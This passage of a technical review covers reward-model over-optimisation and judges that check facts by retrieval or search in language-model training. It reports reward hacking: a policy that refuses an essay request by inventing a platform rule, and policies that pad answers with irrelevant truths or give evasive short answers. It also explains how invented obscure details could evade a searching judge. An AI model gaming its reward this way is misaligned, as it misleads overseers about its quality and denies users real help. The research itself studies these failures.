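The peak is at d = e^(A/B − 1), where the derivative is zero. A was about the same for proxies of all sizes, but B was smaller for larger proxies, so their peaks came later and higher. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A KL penalty worked like stopping early. It gave no better gold score at a given distance from the initial policy, though the researchers warn that this may depend on their settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the same formula fits methods that train directly on preferences, with no separate reward model.

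Gao and colleagues could not find an equally clean rule for the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Once K exceeds about log M, moving further from the initial policy brings no more real improvement and risks over-optimisation. Going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the square root of log M by only a quarter. They tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, and it explained 97% to 99% of the variation.

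### Generative judges under the same pressure

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) repeated Gao's design with generative judges and used GPT-OSS-120B as the gold judge. On a fixed test, a 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning agreed with the gold judge slightly better than a 4-billion-parameter judge with reasoning (0.88 against 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement). But in training, policies graded by judges without reasoning ended up severely hacking the reward, whatever the judge's size, while those graded by reasoning judges kept earning higher scores from the gold judge.

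However, the best of these policies had also learned to fool the gold judge. Asked for a short essay on good habits, it refused, invented a platform rule against writing essays, and added a note praising its refusal. It did something similar in all 100 outputs the researchers inspected. On a different benchmark, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, this policy's creative writing was preferred to that of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. A rising gold score is therefore weak evidence of real improvement if the gold judge is a language model.

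*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) is the broadest comparison of generative judges as trainers. The researchers used pairs of short stories written on Reddit in response to the same prompt, and counted the story with more votes as better. They trained a 32-billion-parameter gold judge on 21,000 pairs to give its verdict without reasoning, and it agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. The gold judge then relabelled about 21,800 other pairs, which they used to train proxy judges of five sizes, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. "Answer-only" proxies learned to imitate the gold verdict directly, while "thinking" proxies reasoned first and learned through GRPO.

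The policies had 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. At each step a policy wrote two stories per prompt, the proxy picked the better one, and an update called direct preference optimisation made that story more likely relative to the other. The gold judge compared stories from different stages of training, and the researchers turned its choices into Elo ratings, as used in chess.

Thinking judges were more accurate on the fixed test at every size, but answer-only judges produced the policy with the higher peak rating in seven of eight matched settings. Across all eight, their policies peaked 126 points higher on average, a lead that corresponds to winning about two thirds of comparisons. Even within one thinking judge's training, an earlier version with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than a later version with 82.3%. In one run with a thinking judge, the policy's rating from the judge that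 trained it rose from 1,808 to 1,972 while its gold rating fell from 803 to 501.

Larger judges gave better results even when the judge was larger than the policy. Across 16 combinations, doubling the judge's size was associated with a gain of 136 points for answer-only judges and 116 for thinking judges. These "laws" are curves fitted afterwards to a small grid, with one run per setting. Weaker regularisation also improved gold ratings, which suggests that most of these runs stopped before the worst over-optimisation.

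These results don't establish that reasoning makes a judge worse at training, because the two kinds of judge were also trained by different methods. The gold judge is an answer-only model from the same Qwen3 family, so it may share the answer-only judges' preferences. When a different Qwen3 model compared 80 pairs of stories, it preferred the answer-only policies' work in 42, which is no better than chance. In one setting, 94% of the answer-only policy's best-rated stories opened with the same line. All the main experiments used creative writing, where a judge usually has no fact to look up.

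### An audit of false accepts

When a program can check a criterion, Yu and colleagues' grader uses a language model to copy the relevant value out of the answer, and the program compares that value with the target. A language model judges the other criteria. The model that copies the value doesn't receive the target, and neither model receives the image.

The test of these precautions used 1,000 ordinary answers and 1,000 constructed bad ones, 250 of each of four kinds. The table gives accuracy on the ordinary answers and the false accept rate on the bad ones, in percent.

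| Grader | Accuracy, ordinary answers | No final answer | Irrelevant | Wrong but plausible | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.0 | 11.5 | 1.5 | 5.6 | 18.0 |
| Also sees the image | 94.9 | 14.1 | 2.1 | 6.6 | 18.7 |
| Also sees the targets | 94.6 | 15.7 | 1.9 | 7.5 | 22.4 |
| No program checks | 95.3 | 15.1 | 1.9 | 7.1 | 21.2 |

The grader without program checks performs best of the four on ordinary answers, but it accepts more of every kind of bad answer than the standard grader, which itself passed 18% of the adversarial answers. A likely reason for the errors in the third row is that the model copies the target it was shown instead of what is written in the answer. The differences between the graders are modest, and the audit can't show how often a policy would discover adversarial answers by itself.

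### Graders that search

The arithmetic of accept rates applies to any grader with a binary reward, but a searching judge's rates vary greatly from question to question. For example, a judge that accepts answers unless it finds a contradiction might wrongly reject 5% of true answers, and catch 60% of false answers on well-documented subjects but only 20% on obscure ones. J, the accept rate for true answers minus the accept rate for false ones, is then 0.55 on well-documented subjects and 0.15 on obscure ones. False answers receive an average reward of 0.4 on well-documented subjects and 0.8 on obscure ones. A policy that can't produce the correct answer can therefore double its expected reward, without an odd trigger word, by replacing a checkable error with an invented detail that nobody has written about.

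A stale page is worse because, with last year's pages, J for the question about this year's EMNLP conference can fall to −1 even if the average J is high. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found that corrections designed for random errors give no significant improvement when the errors depend on the question. According to Gupta and Joshi, only rechecking the labels helped. For a grader that searches, that would mean replacing the stale pages.

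Grading a whole group of answers from the same passages may make some errors less harmful, since GRPO cancels any error that raises or lowers all the group's rewards equally. If the grader searches separately for each answer, two identical answers can get different rewards. In a coding experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, corrupting the rewards of up to 15% of whole groups lowered performance by less than 2 points, while flipping 10% of individual rewards lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points. There seems to be no comparable experiment on retrieved evidence.

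A judge that has read that the studio opened in 1948 may give credit to an answer that says only "after the war". The audit by Yu and colleagues suggests extracting the claims before any model sees the evidence, as VeriScore does, which should reduce this risk. SAGE's final step, by contrast, shows the judge everything at once.

The over-optimisation curves may not apply to graders that search. The proof by Aouad and colleagues assumes that the stored comparisons are the only source of information about which answers are better, but each search can add new information. Gupta and Joshi found audits of agentic verification, the category closest to a judge that chooses its own searches, but no experiments that trained a policy with it. Of the 46 training studies in their survey, 44 used a Qwen model, and most of the tasks were mathematical.

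An informative experiment would train the same policy against a judge with search and one without, and have people check samples of the newly accepted claims throughout training. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a similar check for judges without search, using a panel of stronger models instead of people. With a strong judge, the panel rejected 15% to 21% of newly credited medical criteria, with no upward trend. Gupta and Joshi report that this share grew from 39% to 65% with a weak judge.

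## Training results with retrieval-checked rewards

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* comes closest to that experiment. Chen, Asai and colleagues trained the same two policies with several rewards, including one that compares the whole answer with retrieved pages, one that checks it claim by claim, and one that uses no retrieval. No other published experiment shows as fully what a retrieval-checked reward does to a policy, although people did not check the results and the judge did not choose its own searches.

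### The binary-reward experiment

The policies were Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B. The prompts came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with OpenAI's models, and GPT-4.1 selected those whose answers contained checkable facts. The policy wrote eight answers to each prompt. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, compared each answer with the web pages stored for that prompt, and the reward was 1 if it found no contradiction and 0 otherwise. It was instructed not to count omissions as errors. Training typically ran for 2,000 steps with 16 prompts per step, so Qwen3-32B checked about 256,000 answers.

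For comparison, Chen, Asai and colleagues also used VeriScore, run on the same stored pages, and a judge without documents that rated an answer's overall quality from 0 to 10 as rewards. They also tried two methods that use answers collected once, before training. Supervised fine-tuning trained the model to imitate the answer with the best VeriScore result out of eight, and direct preference optimisation (DPO) trained it on pairs of answers with a large gap in accuracy.

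In the long-answer tests, the policy wrote biographies and descriptions of a wide range of subjects, many of them obscure. GPT-4.1 split each answer into claims, and GPT-4.1-mini compared each claim with ten retrieved passages. The hallucination rate is the share of claims the passages did not support. The short questions came from PopQA and from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The policy could answer "I don't know", and the hallucination rate here is the share of questions it answered wrongly. AlpacaEval measures the general quality of chat answers, and higher scores are better.

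| Training | 8B, long | 8B, short | 8B, AlpacaEval | 4B, long | 4B, short | 4B, AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9 | 60.6 | 54.7 | 66.2 | 68.7 | 41.7 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 60.9 | 60.2 | 55.7 | 63.8 | 69.2 | 41.2 |
| DPO | 53.4 | 57.2 | 53.0 | 58.7 | 68.5 | 39.6 |
| Judge without search | 65.4 | 58.4 | 55.0 | 68.1 | 67.2 | 42.3 |
| VeriScore | 40.6 | 42.3 | 42.2 | 46.9 | 62.2 | 38.4 |
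| No contradiction found | 37.5 | 27.6 | 53.9 | 37.7 | 41.9 | 43.0 |

On long answers, the 8-billion-parameter model did only slightly better with the contradiction reward than with VeriScore, and nearly all of the difference was in biographies, where the rates were 45.8% with the contradiction reward and 51.7% with VeriScore (lower is better). On the other set of long answers, the rates were 29.2% and 29.5%. The two rewards differed more on short questions and on AlpacaEval, where training with VeriScore lowered the model's score by 12.5 points.

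The VeriScore run lasted only 1,000 steps, because longer training damaged the model's other abilities. Some of the contradiction reward's lead may therefore come from longer training, although being able to train longer without damage is itself an advantage. On ten tests of general ability, including mathematics and code, the 8-billion-parameter model's average rose from 61.6 to 62.2 with the contradiction reward and fell to 59.6 with VeriScore. The smaller model lost half a point with the contradiction reward and 1.2 points with VeriScore.

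Training with the judge that had no search made long answers less accurate, but this is a poor test of what retrieval adds. The judge was rating general quality, and its rating rose by only 0.1 when the researchers corrected the factual error in a sample answer. The increase from 61.9% to 65.4% shows what can happen when a reward takes little account of accuracy. A better control would have been the same Qwen3-32B judge, prompted to look for factual errors without search.

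### What the policy learned to leave out

On average, the 8-billion-parameter model made 30.0 claims per biography before training and 13.6 afterwards. Correct claims hardly changed, from 8.8 to 8.6, while unsupported claims fell from 21.2 to 5.0. (These averages give a hallucination rate of 37% after training. The paper reports 45.8%, probably because it averages the rates of individual answers.) The model's AlpacaEval answers also became shorter, but they won about as often as before, even without the usual correction for length.

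The policy learned to abstain on short questions. The percentages below are calculated from the paper's error rates and the policy's accuracy on attempted questions.

| Questions | Stage | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | Before training | 20 | 71 | 8 |
| PopQA | After training | 18 | 27 | 55 |
| GPQA | Before training | 49 | 50 | 1 |
| GPQA | After training | 44 | 28 | 28 |

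The policy lost one right answer for about every 18 wrong ones it avoided on PopQA, and one for about every five on GPQA. When the researchers told it to guess instead of abstaining, its accuracy was almost the same as before training (20.6% against 20.2% on PopQA, and 48.8% against 48.2% on GPQA). Training therefore changed when the policy answers, with little effect on the facts it has stored.

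"I don't know" contradicts nothing, so it gets a reward of 1, the same as a right answer, whereas Reflection's scheme gives it 0.5. A policy that abstained on every question would therefore get the full reward. The KL penalty discourages this. The policy that maximises reward minus the penalty multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(reward / β), then normalises. The probabilities of right answers and abstentions grow by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same, and with a small β wrong answers become very unlikely.

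| Question | Right, wrong, abstain: before | Right, wrong, abstain: after |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 90%, 8%, 2% | 98%, 0%, 2% |
| Obscure | 1%, 95%, 4% | 20%, 0%, 80% |

The same reward leads the policy to answer the familiar question and abstain on the obscure one, although neither question was labeled as familiar or obscure. The method needs a starting model that occasionally abstains, because training can only reinforce responses that the policy sometimes samples. Chen, Asai and colleagues started from fully trained models, which could already abstain.

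### How the policies exploited the rewards

An all-or-nothing reward favours saying less, and with the penalty β at 0.001 the policy learned to write very short, uninformative answers. Its hallucination rate fell, but so did its AlpacaEval score. Raising β to 0.003 prevented this. However, the main experiment also used 0.001 and got good results with the 8-billion-parameter model. The test of different values presumably used the smaller model, in which case a developer would have to tune β for each policy.

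With VeriScore as the reward, the policy also learned to add true statements that had little to do with the question and to replace specific details with general statements that could hardly be wrong. For example, an answer about Herman Leonard could earn credit by stating that he was a photographer and that photographers use light.

Chen, Asai and colleagues tried three more rewards to find out which part of their design mattered:

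- They turned VeriScore into a pass or fail, with a pass for any score above 0.5. The reward was still sensitive to the style of the answer, and general quality fell.
- They rewarded the share of claims that the pages did not contradict. This removes some noise, since every answer gets the same reward if all the pages are irrelevant, but the policy again drifted towards true statements that were less relevant.
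- They kept the whole-answer check and had the judge rate factuality from 0 to 10. The policy exploited the judge's preference for certain styles.

They conclude that the reward must be binary and cover the whole answer. The third test supports this well because it changed little except the scale. The first test is weaker evidence because it changed both the strictness and the method of checking. A threshold of 0.5 can pass an answer in which nearly half the claims are unsupported, whereas the main design fails an answer for a single contradiction. A run that required every claim to pass would have separated their effects.

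### VeriScore with a reward for relevance

In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues found the same problem and tried to correct it within the reward. In an early experiment, they asked a model who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney and that details of his work were not readily available, then listed many correct facts about immigration law, which is the kind of answer that VeriScore rates highly.

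Their policy was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It first learned to imitate its own most accurate answers to 3,000 synthetic prompts, then trained with GRPO on 4,000 more. During training, a program ran a live Google search for each claim, and Llama 3.3 70B compared the claim with the results. If an answer makes T claims and the evidence supports F of them, the reward is

R = F / (T + 1) + λ · log(1 + F) + μ · W

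The first term is close to precision, and the second rewards detail. W is 1 if a language model rates the answer above one from the original model, and 0 if it doesn't. An answer in the wrong format gets −1.

The table gives averages over six sets of questions. The last column is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Preferred |
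|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.0 | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0 |
| Precision only | 69.7 | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5 |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5 | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9 |
| Precision and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1 | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4 |
| All three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1 | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8 |
| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0 | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7 |

The run with the highest precision and nearly the most detail had the lowest preference rate when GPT-4o judged the answers. By VeriScore alone, it would have looked like the best model in the table. Adding the relevance term to the precision reward lowered precision by 1.6 points and raised the preference rate by 10.9 points.

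The number of supported claims rose from 23.5 to 30.0, although a reward for precision might be expected to shorten the answers. The formula may explain the increase. The 1 in T + 1 prevents division by zero, but it also means that an answer consisting of one true claim scores 0.5, while an answer consisting of thirty true claims scores 0.97. Adding safe claims to an answer also raises the share of its claims that are true.

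The effect of the detail term is harder to explain. With λ at 0.01, an increase from 30 to 38 supported claims adds only about 0.002 to the reward, so some of the difference between the second and third rows may be chance variation between runs.

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues compare their method with DPO, which reached almost the same precision (67.8%) but a preference rate of 37.8%. They attribute the gap to both online training and the more complete reward. Because they chose the DPO pairs by precision, with a limit on differences in length, DPO is more fairly compared with the online run that rewarded only precision, which had a preference rate of 43.5%. By that comparison, online training accounts for about a third of the improvement in preference rate and the relevance term for the rest.

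Chen, Asai and colleagues appear to have used VeriScore without a relevance term, so the fall in AlpacaEval from 54.7 to 42.2 in their experiment doesn't show that every claim-by-claim reward damages general quality. Nobody seems to have compared the contradiction reward with a claim-by-claim reward that has a well-tuned relevance term, using the same number of training steps for both.

### A much weaker replication

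*Only Say What You Know* comes close to such a comparison. It trained five models with the contradiction reward and with a VeriScore reward that included terms for detail and relevance, then measured the results on five sets of questions using VeriScore run on GPT-5. The gains were far smaller than in the original papers.

| Policy | Precision: before | Contradiction | VeriScore | Recall: before | Contradiction | VeriScore |
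|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 55.1 | 54.9 | 55.5 | 75.0 | 73.2 | 73.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.2 | 62.7 | 60.3 | 79.4 | 76.2 | 78.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 62.7 | 63.8 | 64.9 | 79.9 | 80.7 | 81.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 56.4 | 54.6 | 54.4 | 63.2 | 74.8 | 73.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.9 | 62.6 | 63.0 | 67.7 | 81.0 | 80.6 |

The Llama models learned to make a larger number of supported claims, but their precision did not improve. The Qwen models barely changed. The original experiment and the replication differed most on biographies. In the original experiment, the contradiction reward raised the share of supported claims in Qwen3-8B's biographies from 23.8% to 54.2%. In the replication, the share went from 30.7% to 29.6%.

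The two teams used different prompts, evidence and models to check the claims, and *Only Say What You Know* gives few details of how it trained these two baselines. Its researchers were promoting another method, so they had less reason to tune the rewards they compared it with. Still, the large gains in the original papers may depend on settings that other developers would have to rediscover.

The competing method also relies on retrieval, using VeriScore to label each step of a model's reasoning as reliable or unreliable. GPT-5 then rewrites the answer using only the reliable steps, and the model learns to imitate both the labels and the rewritten answer. Qwen3-8B's precision rose from 60.2% to 70.8%, but its recall fell from 79.4% to 73.1%. Retrieved evidence can therefore improve factual accuracy without serving as a reward, at least by this measure.

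### How far to trust the factuality tests

All of these tests use retrieval, so they may share blind spots with the rewards. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues trained and tested with VeriScore, but used different models to extract and check the claims. They acknowledge that their policy may have learned the preferences of that system.

The contradiction experiment is less exposed to this problem because its reward passes claims that the evidence doesn't mention, while its test counts them as hallucinations. VeriScore works more like the test, yet the policy trained with VeriScore did worse on the test.

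Because the test differs from the reward, it also helps detect reward hacking. A policy could satisfy the contradiction reward by inventing details that no page mentions, but the test would count each of them as a hallucination. Unsupported claims fell from 21.2 to 5.0 per biography, which is good evidence that this did not happen on a large scale.

However, the training data made that kind of hacking less likely. Chen, Asai and colleagues dropped prompts with fewer than three pages, so the policy trained on subjects where a page had a fair chance of contradicting a false claim. It trained hardly at all on obscure subjects, where invented claims are least likely to be caught. A developer who kept those prompts might get a different result.

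The stored pages also stayed the same throughout training, so the experiment does not show how a policy responds when its grader's evidence changes or when the grader can search again after an inconclusive result.

The test is biased against obscure facts. If a claim is true but the ten passages don't support it, the test counts it as a hallucination, and dropping it looks like an improvement. Some of the 16 or so unsupported claims that disappeared from each biography were probably true, and human checks could show how many. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues decided against human checks because of the cost, citing an estimate of $4 per answer. At that price, checking a sample of 500 answers would cost $2,000.

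### Comparisons with other reward models

Neither experiment included a scalar reward model trained on preferences. Li and colleagues seem to have published the only comparison with such a model during reinforcement learning. They trained a policy based on Vicuna-7B with PPO, once with an ordinary scalar reward model and once with Themis, a reward model that searches and then outputs a score. The policy's perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts a given text, was 8.14 before reinforcement learning, 8.10 after training with the scalar model and 7.88 after training with Themis.

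Perplexity does not measure whether a model's own answers are true. In a more useful test, people compared the two policies' answers to 200 prompts. They preferred the answers of the policy trained with Themis in all four subject areas, with substantial gains in factual questions and arithmetic. The paper gives the win rate as 32% in one place and +32% in another, so it isn't clear whether this is the share of wins or the margin over losses.

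Search may have contributed little to these results. On Themis's fixed tests, the calendar, weather service and translator brought large gains, while Wikipedia search made little difference and Google search helped in only some runs. Themis also generates its reasoning before each score, so it uses far more computation than the scalar model. The policy is a 2023 model, and nobody seems to have repeated the comparison with a current one.

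Hu and colleagues used OpenRM to choose the preferred and rejected answers in UltraFeedback, a large set of prompts with several answers each, and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the pairs with DPO. They did the same with RM-R1, which does not search. TruthfulQA consists of questions that invite common misconceptions, and MMLU-Pro covers academic subjects.

| Test | Before training | Pairs chosen by RM-R1 | Pairs chosen by OpenRM |
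|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 39.0 | 41.0 | 43.3 |
| MMLU-Pro | 48.6 | 48.8 | 50.6 |
| TriviaQA | 50.2 | 51.5 | 50.1 |
| Average | 45.9 | 47.1 | 48.0 |

OpenRM's lead averages 0.9 points, which could easily be due to chance. The policy trained with OpenRM did not improve on TriviaQA, the most direct test of factual recall. A 3-billion-parameter policy gained an average of 1.5 points with OpenRM and 0.4 with RM-R1, and this time TriviaQA improved too. OpenRM also matched UltraFeedback's labels more often (75.2% against 68.9%), so it may simply be the better judge of general quality.

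This experiment is a much weaker test of the grader than reinforcement learning is. OpenRM made its choices once, from existing answers. The policy never wrote new answers for OpenRM to grade, so it could not learn to exploit OpenRM's errors.

### A verifier that inspects a computer

*VeriCUA* reports a more recent experiment in which the verifier also gathers its own evidence during reinforcement learning. The policy is an agent, based on a 4-billion-parameter model, that operates desktop software instead of answering factual questions. After each attempt, the verifier looks at recent screenshots and lists what must be true if the task succeeded. If the screenshots don't show whether something on the list is true, the verifier can send a second model to inspect the computer, for example by opening a settings menu.

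The researchers trained the same agent with three different graders and gave it four attempts at each of 280 tasks. The table shows how many tasks the agent completed at least once, converted from the researchers' percentages. The agent trained only on the tasks in the first column.

| Grader used in training | One application (206 tasks) | Several applications (74 tasks) | All |
|---|---|---|---|
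| No training | 110 | 13 | 123 |
| ZeroGUI, which sees only screenshots | 112 | 15 | 127 |
| VeriCUA's verifier, prompted | 113 | 15 | 128 |
| VeriCUA's verifier, trained | 115 | 17 | 132 |

The results are in the order one would hope for, but the differences are small. The prompted verifier, which can inspect the computer, led to one more completed task than the grader that sees only screenshots. The trained verifier led to four more than the prompted one.

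A program can check whether each of these tasks succeeded, so the researchers could also measure the verifier's errors while the agent was learning, which none of the factuality experiments did. The trained verifier agreed with the program on 81.4% of attempts, compared with 82.0% on an earlier fixed test, so its accuracy apparently held up as the agent changed. The prompted verifier agreed on 77.8% of attempts. The trained verifier's false reject rate was 4.6%, against 10.0% for the prompted one. Since 18.6% of the trained verifier's judgements were wrong, most of its errors were apparently false accepts, which a policy can exploit.

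The verifiers seldom inspected the computer during training (the reported rates were 4.28% for the trained verifier and 5.70% for the prompted one), so the great majority of rewards seem to have been based on screenshots alone. On the fixed test, allowing up to two rounds of inspection raised agreement from 74.1% to 82.0%. But the better results in training may come more from better reading of the screenshots than from the extra evidence.

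Inspecting the settings menu shows the actual state of the computer, whereas a web search may return a page that is wrong, out of date or about someone else. Results from *VeriCUA* are therefore likely to be more favourable than those from a judge that searches the web.

### Judges that choose their own queries

Li and colleagues trained a policy with Themis, a judge that writes its own search queries, although search was only one of its several tools. No later experiment on factual questions seems to have trained a policy with such a judge. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues searched the live web, but a program used each claim as the query. Zhang and colleagues trained a verifier that can search, but used it to choose among finished answers rather than to train a policy.

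Some related systems from 2026 use search for purposes other than finding evidence about a particular answer. In *RLAR* (2026), an agent assembles the graders for a training run. It searches Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, for a reward model that suits the task, then downloads it and writes the code to run it. For mathematics and programming, it writes a checking program instead.

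The OpenWebRL system may come closer. According to the survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), it bases its rewards on checks of the live web, which avoids stale pages but doesn't require a judge that writes its own queries.

Scalar reward models are still used even to train policies that search. *Cross-Domain Hybrid OPD for Generalizable Search Agents* (2026) grades most tasks with rules, program tests or models that compare the answer with a reference. For search tasks, it uses a scalar reward model that is trained on preference pairs and, unlike the policy, cannot look things up.

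There also seems to be no comparison between a searching judge and a scalar model when both runs use the same amount of computation. Such a comparison could give the scalar model a larger network, more preference data or more training steps to make up the difference. Without one, a policy trained with the searching judge might be better because of the search or just because of the extra computation.

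AI companies disclose little about how they use retrieval in training rewards. xAI said it used "agentic reasoning models as reward models" for Grok 4.1, which it released in November 2025. It did not say whether these models search, and an agentic model might only run code or use other tools. Reflection reports that, for Beam, it used search to verify the reference answers before training, not to check each new answer.

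## Cost, and the combination of scalar and searching graders

A searching judge costs far more to run than a scalar reward model. For a rough estimate, suppose that each training step uses 512 prompts, the policy writes eight answers to each, and the judge makes four searches per answer. The judge then makes 16,384 searches per step to grade 4,096 answers, or about 16 million searches over 1,000 steps. A scalar reward model needs 4,096 forward passes per step and no searches.

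### Money, reading and waiting

*VeriFastScore* puts the cost of VeriScore's 23 searches per answer at $0.01725, or 75 cents per thousand searches. At that price, searches for the run above would cost about $12 per step and $12,300 in total. Claim-by-claim checking would cost more. In *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that VeriScore made about 33 searches per answer on a set of 50 answers. At that rate, the run would need roughly 134 million searches, which would cost about $100,000.

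Reading the evidence may cost more than searching for it. In the same measurements, VeriScore gave its language model about 336,000 tokens per answer, presumably because it repeats instructions and evidence for every claim. At 4,096 answers per step, that comes to 1.4 billion tokens, compared with 16 million for a judge that reads 4,000 tokens of evidence per answer.

Running searches in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the number of searches. It cut VeriScore's time per answer from 235 seconds to 11 in tests by Li, Wang and colleagues. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues cut the time from two minutes to under five seconds by sending claims to the language model in batches and starting each search before the last one finished. A judge like SAGE can't run its searches in parallel within one answer, because it reads each result before writing the next query.

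The update usually has to wait for the slowest search, because GRPO can't compute a group's advantages until every answer in it has a reward. If one search in a thousand stalls, about 16 will stall in each step, and the chance that none will is less than one in ten million. A time limit ends the wait, but the judge must then grade some answers with evidence missing.

Live search also makes experiments harder to repeat. If a developer reruns training with a different learning rate, the judge may see different pages, and either change could explain a difference in the results. A scalar model scores a given answer the same every time, apart from tiny rounding differences.

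### Storing pages and reading them once

The simplest way to reduce searches is to search once per prompt before training and store the pages, as Chen, Asai and colleagues did. The run above would then need at most 512,000 searches instead of 16 million, and a repeat run could reuse the stored pages. But the pages go out of date and may not cover made-up claims in the policy's later answers. A compromise is to search during training but share the results within a group. If the query is "When did Herman Leonard open his Greenwich Village studio?", one set of results can be used to check all eight answers.

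Chen, Asai and colleagues got two to four times the throughput of VeriScore, depending on the length of the answers, by checking the whole answer at once. Both methods worked from stored pages, so the gain came from less reading rather than fewer searches. Checking this way leaves the developer with no record of which claims failed, and it still took four copies of a 32-billion-parameter model on a machine with eight H100 processors.

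*VeriFastScore* also describes an attempt to train a reward model that reads the answer and its evidence and outputs a score directly, without listing any claims. The attempt included two designs for the scoring layer, as well as training the model to write out the claims and verdicts alongside the score, but it was abandoned because the scores correlated poorly with the correct ones. One failed attempt doesn't rule the idea out, but it suggests that a scalar model won't check facts well just because it is given the evidence.

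### Collecting the facts before training

A developer can also do the searching and most of the reading in advance, so that a small model only has to compare each answer with a list of facts. *An Efficient Rubric-Based Generative Verifier for Search-Augmented LLMs* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents such a system, Search-Gen-V, built to grade models that search before they answer.

To compile the list of facts for a question, the system retrieves passages and has a large model write new queries from each one, for example by changing a name or a date. It discards passages from the wrong period and stops searching when it finds nothing new. The large model then extracts facts of about 10 to 20 words, merges duplicates, and marks each fact as vital (weight 1) or useful (weight 0.5). Search-Gen-V reads the answer paragraph by paragraph and scores each fact 1 if the answer states it, 0.5 if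 the answer states only part of it, and 0 otherwise. The reward is the weighted average of these scores.

Suppose the list for Herman Leonard has two vital facts and two useful ones. An answer that states one vital fact, half of the other and one useful fact scores (1 + 0.5 + 0.5) / 3, or 0.67. Adding an invented studio in Chicago would not lower the score, because the formula has no penalty for false claims. Since the reward measures only coverage, a policy could raise it by writing long answers full of guesses, although Ma and colleagues describe it as resistant to hacking.

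The verifier has 4 billion parameters. It learned to match labels from Gemini 2.5 Flash, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning. The table compares its F1, averaged over the possible labels, with that of the untrained model and a model with 235 billion parameters. The last column is for a combined grader, in which the model checks only answers that don't exactly match the reference.

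| Verifier | Long answers, 84 questions | Research reports | HotpotQA | HotpotQA, after exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.93 |
| Search-Gen-V, 4B | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.95 |

On long answers, training closed most of the gap to a model almost 60 times as large. On HotpotQA, training made little difference to the combined grader. Exact matching alone scored 0.82, higher than any model alone, and adding even the untrained model raised the score to 0.93. All these figures measure agreement with Gemini, which supplied the correct labels. An F1 of 0.57 on research reports would make the reward noisy.

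Compiling the facts took one to two hours per question on average. For 3,000 questions, that is 3,000 to 6,000 hours, although many questions can be processed in parallel and the lists can be reused in later training runs. Ma and colleagues had not yet trained a policy with the verifier.

Li, Wang and colleagues trained policies with facts collected in advance, and the preparation took only 20 hours for about 13,000 questions. They sampled eight answers to each question from the original model, split them into claims and checked the claims against a stored copy of Wikipedia. The supported claims became a checklist of about 11 facts per question. They also used the supported and refuted claims to train a second model that estimates, without searching, whether a claim is true. They rewarded the policy for covering the checklist and for making claims the second model rated as true.

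Computing these rewards took 127 seconds per training step of 512 answers, compared with 1,056 seconds for FActScore, so the time saved would make up for the preparation after about 80 steps. The resulting policy did slightly better on three of four factuality benchmarks than one trained with FActScore and a bonus for the number of claims. However, the checklist can contain only what the original model produced in eight attempts. The rest of the method depends on the second model, whose 14-billion-parameter version was about 83% accurate on a balanced test, compared with 81% for the same base model with just a few examples in its prompt.

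### Searching only where it can matter

Some searches can't affect the policy. If all eight answers to a short question give the year 1948, they all earn the same reward whatever the search finds, so every advantage is zero. A program could skip the search for these groups.

When the answers differ, a grader that uses little compute can go first, followed by one that uses more if the first is unsure. The Fast-Slow Thinking RM of Wu and colleagues does this within one model. It gives a quick verdict, A or B, and reasons in writing only if the probabilities of A and B are close and other tokens also receive substantial probability.

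For the 8-billion-parameter version, a quick verdict takes 0.12 seconds and a reasoned one takes 27 seconds. Combining the two averaged 84.3% accuracy over three benchmarks, against 84.2% for reasoning every time, and used 22.5% fewer tokens and 27.1% less time. It cut time by 44% on RewardBench but by only 9.5% on the harder JudgeBench.

The quick verdict was final in 5,687 of 14,632 cases, or 39%. If the same share of answers could skip the search, the run described at the start of this section would need about 10,000 searches per step instead of 16,384. Of the final quick verdicts, 214 were wrong, and reasoning would have corrected only 64 of those.

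For factual questions, confident errors are a bigger problem. If a judge searches only when its confidence is low, and it is highly confident that Erica Campbell sang the "Half & Half" theme song, it will never run the search that would correct the mistake. *Reason Only When Needed* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses agreement instead of confidence. Its model makes several quick attempts and skips the reasoning if at least 80% of them agree, which happened in about 58% of cases. This method can also miss confident errors, because a false memory can produce the same wrong answer every time.

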